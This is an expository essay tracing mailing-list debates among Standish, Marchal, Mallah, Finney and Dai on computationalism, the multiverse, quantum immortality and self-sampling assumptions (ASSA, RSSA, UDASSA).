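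Standish was circulating a draft of the 2016 paper by March 2015. In May the physicist Bruce Kellett objected on the list that the Movie Graph Argument never makes matter redundant, because the film and projector are physical too. The film cannot respond to new inputs, but everyone had agreed that it could reproduce this one experience. Standish replied that a conscious film was not obviously absurd. He thought the argument went wrong earlier, in supposing that a replay creates a further conscious moment. He was less sure about a recording that molecules formed by chance, with no original computation. He decided that "the intuition pump has simply run dry" and did not think the argument helped.

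He concedes more to Marchal in his view of replays than he seems to. If the original run has an experience and a physically identical replay adds none, then experience depends on more than the physical activity at the time. The 2016 paper makes a similar point and adds that the experience depends on the original computation alone.

The paper mainly proposes that Olympia is a problem only in a single universe. If Everett's many-worlds interpretation is true, noise or a different input changed the water level in some other branches, and the Klaras run there. Hanging metal in their gears therefore changes what happens physically in those branches.

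That avoids the contradiction, but the toothache here would then depend on events in other branches, which have practically no effect on this one after they separate. Maudlin's argument relied on the premise that causally isolated objects cannot make a difference to an experience. Someone who finds that convincing about pieces of metal is unlikely to reject it for objects in another branch.

Standish also suggested a way out that does not need other branches to exist. Perhaps only computations with unpredictable input from their surroundings can be conscious, in which case Olympia's fixed run would not be conscious. Dreams need not be an exception, because a sleeping brain processes its own random noise.

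Standish's conclusion depends on whether there is one universe or a multiverse. If there is only one, and it is too small to run the dovetailer, he would give up computationalism, as Maudlin does. He thinks the evidence that our surroundings are compatible with our bodies supports physical supervenience. If there is a multiverse, computationalism can be true, but Standish holds that a multiverse is robust, meaning large enough to run the dovetailer. Marchal's first seven steps then apply, and the computer underlying reality does not affect the physics anyone observes.

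### Is a multiverse robust?

Standish counts a universe as robust if it runs enough of the dovetailer to produce every experience a human could have in a lifetime. He argues that even a finite multiverse qualifies, because it is a physical quantum computer in which all those experiences occur somewhere. Menezes was not convinced, and Standish replied in *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*, below a post about the draft, that many worlds can carry out all possible computations because every solution of Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is realised.

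That misdescribes Everett's theory, in which the branches are all parts of one wave function, a single solution of the equation. Standish could make the case another way. If someone tosses 1,000 quantum coins and loads the results into a computer as a program, each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs runs in some branch. With enough coins and a large enough computer, these would include a program for any human experience that a program can produce.

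But the reversal of physics and arithmetic requires every experience to occur with the weight that the dovetailer would give it, and in a multiverse the wave function supplies the weights. Nearly all the weight of seeing a pen fall would belong to ordinary brains near ordinary pens, and hardly any to computers that someone loaded by tossing coins, so physics would still determine what people should expect. Standish allows for "a subtle departure from the universal dovetailer measure", but it is not clear why the departure would be subtle in a universe that never runs a dovetailer. His step from a multiverse to the reversal therefore has a gap unless the computations in arithmetic already count, in which case the multiverse is unnecessary.

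### Descriptions or numbers

Marchal does think they count. In 2019 he listed seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and said that nothing else needs to exist. In his account, observers are programs within that arithmetic that can also reason by mathematical induction. Standish starts instead from all infinite descriptions, almost none of which any program can produce.

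The difference is smaller from an observer's point of view, because Marchal's dovetailer also feeds programs every possible input, a bit at a time, so an observer faces as many endless histories as there are infinite strings. By 2016 Standish accepted that whole-number arithmetic is rich enough to fix the properties of computation, and that if computationalism holds in a robust universe, those properties determine physics. The more important difference is that Standish gives all strings equal weight and lets the observer group them, while Marchal wants to derive the measure from the theory of computation but has not done so.

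### Two routes to quantum mechanics

Each of them has tried to recover quantum mechanics. Standish uses two assumptions about observers. The TIME postulate says that an observer experiences moments in an order, and the PROJECTION postulate says that each observation selects one outcome from those still possible. He represents a state, ψ, as a weighted combination of possibilities, with complex numbers as weights. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 1 at every moment. From this he obtains an equation with the form of Schrödinger's, in suitable units:

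i dψ/dt = Hψ

Here H is the operator that determines how the state changes. Standish does not derive H, which contains most of the physics. The same equation describes a hydrogen atom and a single spin in a magnetic field, and the masses, charges and forces that distinguish them appear only in H. Much of the physics also depends on the complex weights, which can cancel one another and so produce interference. Weighting the strings equally gives only positive weights, which cannot cancel.

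Marchal replaces the person with an ideally truthful machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, and studies what it can prove about itself. If B*p* means that the machine proves *p*, then *p* is physically certain for it when

B*p* and not B(not *p*)

The first part means that *p* holds in every consistent continuation of the machine's beliefs, and the second means that it holds in at least one. The second part is needed because a machine with no consistent continuation would satisfy the first for every *p*. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove that it has a consistent continuation. Marchal then restricts *p* to statements the dovetailer can verify, which are claims that some number has a property a program can check.

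The resulting rules resemble quantum logic, which is used for statements about quantum measurements. In ordinary logic, "A, and either B or C" means the same as "either A and B, or A and C", but in quantum logic it need not. Marchal counts the resemblance as a partial confirmation of computationalism. It is weak evidence so far, because the logic identifies which propositions are certain but gives no probabilities for the rest. Without the missing measure, Marchal cannot calculate, for example, that nine photons in ten will pass through a particular mirror.

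## Which moment of experience to expect: Standish, Mallah and Finney

Even a complete set of weights for possible universes would leave you uncertain which observer you are and which moment of life you are living. Bostrom, whose doomsday paper Dai had recommended to the new list, proposed the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random member of some suitable group of observers, your reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he extended this to time with a strong form of the assumption, in which you should reason as if your present observer moment were a random sample from all the observer moments in its reference class.

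Bostrom's example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 and forgets everything almost at once. Mr. Amnesiac should always give being in Room 1 a probability of 2/3. The answer is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as all moments are equally long. But Bostrom did not specify which moments belong in a reference class, and members of the list argued about that for years.

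### Quantum immortality

They disagreed about an idea called quantum immortality. Suppose quantum events give you an even chance of recovering from an illness. If Everett is right, all outcomes occur, so you recover in some branches and die in others. You experience nothing in the branches where you are dead. Some people conclude that from your own point of view you always recover, and that you will never experience your own death.

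This is only a puzzle about probability, and it gives nobody a reason to take risks. Whatever its solution, the person still dies in the other branches, where family and friends lose them.

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, set out an objection he had been making on the list for years. If people lived forever, nearly all their moments would come at a great age, so we should expect to find ourselves very old, and we don't. Tegmark had accepted that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet. But he doubted that the argument applied to ordinary deaths, in which awareness fades gradually as brain cells fail.

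Standish replied that moments need not all have the same weight. He also denied that your present moment is a random draw from your whole life. In June 2005 he wrote that only the moment of birth should be treated as a draw from an absolute measure, and that each later moment has a weight relative to its predecessor. On this view, everyone is young before they are old, and being 30 is not surprising.

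### The absolute and relative assumptions

Members called Mallah's rule the absolute self-sampling assumption, or ASSA. You reason as if your present moment were a draw from all moments, each with its own weight. Mallah defined it in October 1999 as a ratio:

P(X) = (measure of observations with X) / (measure of all observations)

Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you reason as if your next moment were drawn from the successors of this one. The probability of a particular successor is its measure divided by the total measure of all the successors.

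Mallah, Saibal Mitra and Finney supported the ASSA, while Standish, Marchal and Stathis Papaioannou supported the RSSA. Marchal's copying argument already concerns only what follows a person's present state. Mallah thought there was nothing to debate, and in a message that Standish quoted in August 1999, he called the ASSA a tautology and the RSSA an error.

In July 2000 Standish described the two rules as versions of Bostrom's strong assumption with different reference classes. He thought a class containing a person's whole life was the wrong one for questions about age, because age is a relevant difference between moments. But Bostrom's assumption is about the present moment, which is not one of its own successors. The RSSA is therefore about what comes next instead, which only makes sense if moments have an order, as Standish's TIME postulate says they do.

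Take someone who has an even chance of surviving each decade, in a world where all outcomes occur.

| Rule | Weights of successive decades | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 and so on, for 1,000 decades | 0.8% chance of being in the first eight |
| Branch weights | 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | 50% chance of being in the first, 99.6% of being in the first eight |
| Relative weights | each compared only with other successors of the same moment | certainty of a next moment, if there are no dead ends |

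If all moments have equal weight, Mallah's objection is powerful, since it would be rare to find oneself under 80. But the total weight of the branches in which this person survives halves each decade. If moments have the same weight as their branches, one should expect to be under 80.

This doesn't help a believer in immortality, though, because the hundredth decade has a share of only about one in 10³⁰. Standish's point about unequal weights answers the objection only by making the weight of great age negligible, which is Mallah's conclusion. To defend immortality, Standish needs the RSSA, which divides a branch's weight by the total weight of the successors. The surviving branch has half the original weight, but it contains all the successors, so its probability is 1.

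### Dead ends

That certainty disappears if some moments have no successor. The claim that every moment has a successor is unproved, so Standish calls it the "no cul-de-sac" conjecture. The TIME postulate does not imply it, since an ordered series can end, as the numbers from 1 to 10 do. Quantum mechanics gives some weight to very unlikely events, but a successor also has to be conscious and continue the present experience. Proving the conjecture would require knowing which physical states do that. Marchal's logic of certainty does not prove it either, because he adds the requirement of a consistent continuation separately.

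In the 2009 discussion of Mallah's paper, Mazer also pointed out that even if a successor exists somewhere, there might be some chance that your experience stops. The RSSA excludes this by definition, because it divides all the probability among the successors.

Mazer had tried in 2005 to keep both assumptions. He imagined observer moments as tanks that pump water into one another. The amount of water in a tank is the moment's absolute weight, and the flows out of it give the probabilities of what comes next. If as much flows into each tank as out of it, the levels stay constant. But if no tank is a dead end and the tanks for extreme old age hold very little, the water has to go somewhere else. Mazer suggested "immortality with amnesia", in which a dying person's experience becomes simpler and then turns into that of someone with no memory of the earlier life.

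Standish answered that the two measures could coexist but the two assumptions could not, because each specifies a different measure to sample from. His idea of immortality was also loose. In *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, Standish (2009) predicted only a "good innings", perhaps followed by senility, rebirth into a different consciousness or life as an upload. If rebirth without memories counts as immortality, it is hard to see how this differs from dying while other people live on.

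### Why you are not a baby

In *Theory of Nothing*, Standish argued that Mallah's own reasoning leads to absurdity. If moments lose weight with age, the youngest weigh most, so it should be a mystery that anyone finds themselves an adult.

Whether being an adult is surprising depends on how fast the weight falls with age. If people had an even chance of surviving each decade, half the total weight would come before the age of ten. Ordinary lives are much safer. If each age is weighted by the share of people who reach it, the total over a lifetime equals life expectancy. With a life expectancy of 80 years, the years before 18 contribute at most 18 of the 80, or 22.5 per cent. Adulthood then has more than three-quarters of the weight, so being an adult is unsurprising.

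Mallah gave essentially this answer on 8 February 2009. He wrote that adulthood lasts longer than childhood, and that even if a tenth of people died between the ages of 4 and 30, the difference in weight would be too small to support any conclusion.

Mallah also answered the idea that branching itself reduces a person's measure, since one four-year-old becomes many different adults. If you divide into 1,024 versions, each has on average 1/1,024 of your measure, but together they still have all of it. He credited this point to an earlier post by Mitra.

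Two days later Standish accepted that the measure might fall slowly enough over the first 80 years to weaken his objection, which he said "may be overegged". He still rejected the ASSA.

### Whether experience can become rarer

On 16 November 1998 Mallah had compared branching to having 100 copies of yourself. If 50 of them died, he argued, you had a 50 per cent chance of dying. Finney disagreed the same day. He thought that if 100 computers were running the same conscious program in step and someone switched off 50, the program would not feel it, because there had only ever been one mind. He then imagined connecting the machines' circuits by wires with adjustable resistance. At zero resistance they would be one computer with spare parts, and at infinite resistance they would be 100 separate computers. It seemed unreasonable to him that one mind should become a hundred at some particular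 setting.

Mallah can agree that the program feels nothing. He later wrote that measure affects how common an observation is, "not what it feels like". But his view still requires a reason to count identical copies separately. In November 1999 Mallah admitted that he was assuming a "reasonable" measure based on the physical situation, such as how many times a computation runs. He said the RSSA would need strange and complicated new laws connecting mind and physics.

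Papaioannou tested this in 2009 with a thought experiment about a virtual clock. Two computers run the same minute of your experience, from 5:00 to 5:01, and then a third runs the next minute alone. Mallah said that if you know only that it is about 5:01, you should bet two to one that you are in the earlier minute. Papaioannou replied that once you have seen the clock read 5:00, you can be sure of experiencing the next minute, even if 10¹⁰⁰ machines had run the first.

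These answers do not conflict, because one is about what time it is and the other is about what comes next. Mallah thought that whether the person in the later minute is you was a matter of definition. He also agreed that the measure of very old versions of you never falls to zero, and Greindl told him that by agreeing he had conceded quantum immortality. But Mallah denied that you should expect to survive for a long time just because a few such versions exist.

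He had another argument that a person's measure must be able to fall. Even just after the Big Bang, quantum mechanics gives a slight weight to particles forming a brain by chance, called a Boltzmann brain. Disordered brains of this kind vastly outnumber those that resemble an ordinary person's. If nobody's measure could change after they began to exist, the disordered brains would always outweigh the ordinary ones, and a typical observer would be one of them. Quentin Anciaux objected that this assumes an absolute measure over moments. Standish can't entirely avoid such a measure, because he uses one for the moment of birth. But he could say that a child born through evolution is a new person with a weight of its own, not the continuation of an early chance brain.

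Philosophers are still divided in much the same way. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, counts Tegmark among the "immortalists" and Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace among the "mortalists", who treat branching like chance in a single universe. O'Brien considers the mortalist position tenable, but argues that it commits its defenders to claims that fit badly with their austere version of many worlds.

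### Finney's universal distribution

By July 2005 Finney had decided that exact copies do count. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) combined the ASSA with the universal distribution, which is Schmidhuber's universal prior applied to every pattern of information, including observer moments. In Finney's theory, a pattern's weight is the fraction of all possible programs that output it, and you are more likely to be a pattern with a high weight. He saw that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, but in practice he compared only patterns of roughly human nature and complexity. Time has no special role in the theory, which makes it very different from Standish's.

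A program that lists a moment of experience bit by bit would be very long and have almost no weight. Finney suspected that most of a moment's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that runs a universe in which observers evolve and one that finds and outputs the moment. If the first part takes 500 bits and the second takes 300, the program contributes 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, while a direct listing of a million bits would contribute only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

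The same reasoning reproduces the branch weights in the table. Specifying a branch in which someone has survived 100 separate 50% risks of death takes about 100 more bits, so the weight falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney predicted that we will almost never find ourselves extremely old. He also predicted that aliens do not vastly outnumber humans and that the future will not contain vastly more people than are alive now, because otherwise a typical observer would be an alien or a future person.

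Finney acknowledged that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and that he knew no way to single one out. He also acknowledged that the many-worlds interpretation fits badly, because its universe is so large that finding any particular observer in it takes an enormous number of bits. A single history whose apparent randomness comes from a short program would give that observer far more weight. Finney noted the irony that a theory of all universes might count against many worlds.

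Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, asked how an AI that reasoned by Finney's theory would treat evidence of something uncomputable. In his example, aliens offer to sell us boxes that can determine whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. A sample box passes every test. The AI would still give such boxes a probability of zero and attribute the successes to luck.

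Ben Goertzel passed on a colleague's suggestion that the AI could believe in a box that works for programs up to some enormous size. Dai replied that this wasn't enough, because even after the box had worked on all programs of up to *S* bits, the AI would give only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that the box could handle programs 100 bits longer, while a person would be much more confident.

Finney stood by the theory and concluded that the aliens must be cheating. He thought evidence for or against the universal distribution should come more from mathematics and logic than from experience. He had said in his first post that the distribution is itself uncomputable, but he didn't notice what this implies until a day after replying to Dai. If the distribution governs what we experience, we are already in contact with the kind of infinity he had just called impossible. Dai has the better argument, because a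 rule for learning from experience should not make some discoveries impossible.

Dai, who had originated the approach, explained why he gave it up in *against UD+ASSA* (2007). Suppose you are a program, and someone rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, they make 90 more copies of you. All the copies must then give the same guess about whether it landed on 0, and a correct guess earns money for your family. Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 copies, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. Under the ASSA, you should therefore be 91 per cent sure that the die landed on 0. Yet Dai would guess "not 0", because that helps the family in nine worlds out of ten.

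The example shows that the ASSA's probabilities are not always a guide to choice, but 91 per cent could still be the right degree of belief. Finney's theory may not even imply that figure, as one reader of Dai's post observed. Specifying one copy among 91 takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the copies might only divide up the original weight.

The theory later became known as UDASSA. Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011, according to the LessWrong wiki page *UDASSA*. Dai told Christiano that he had abandoned the theory for updateless decision theory, in which an agent compares the results of possible policies without first working out which observer it is. The page also lists essays on the theory by Joe Carlsmith (2021) and Jacob Falkovich (2023).
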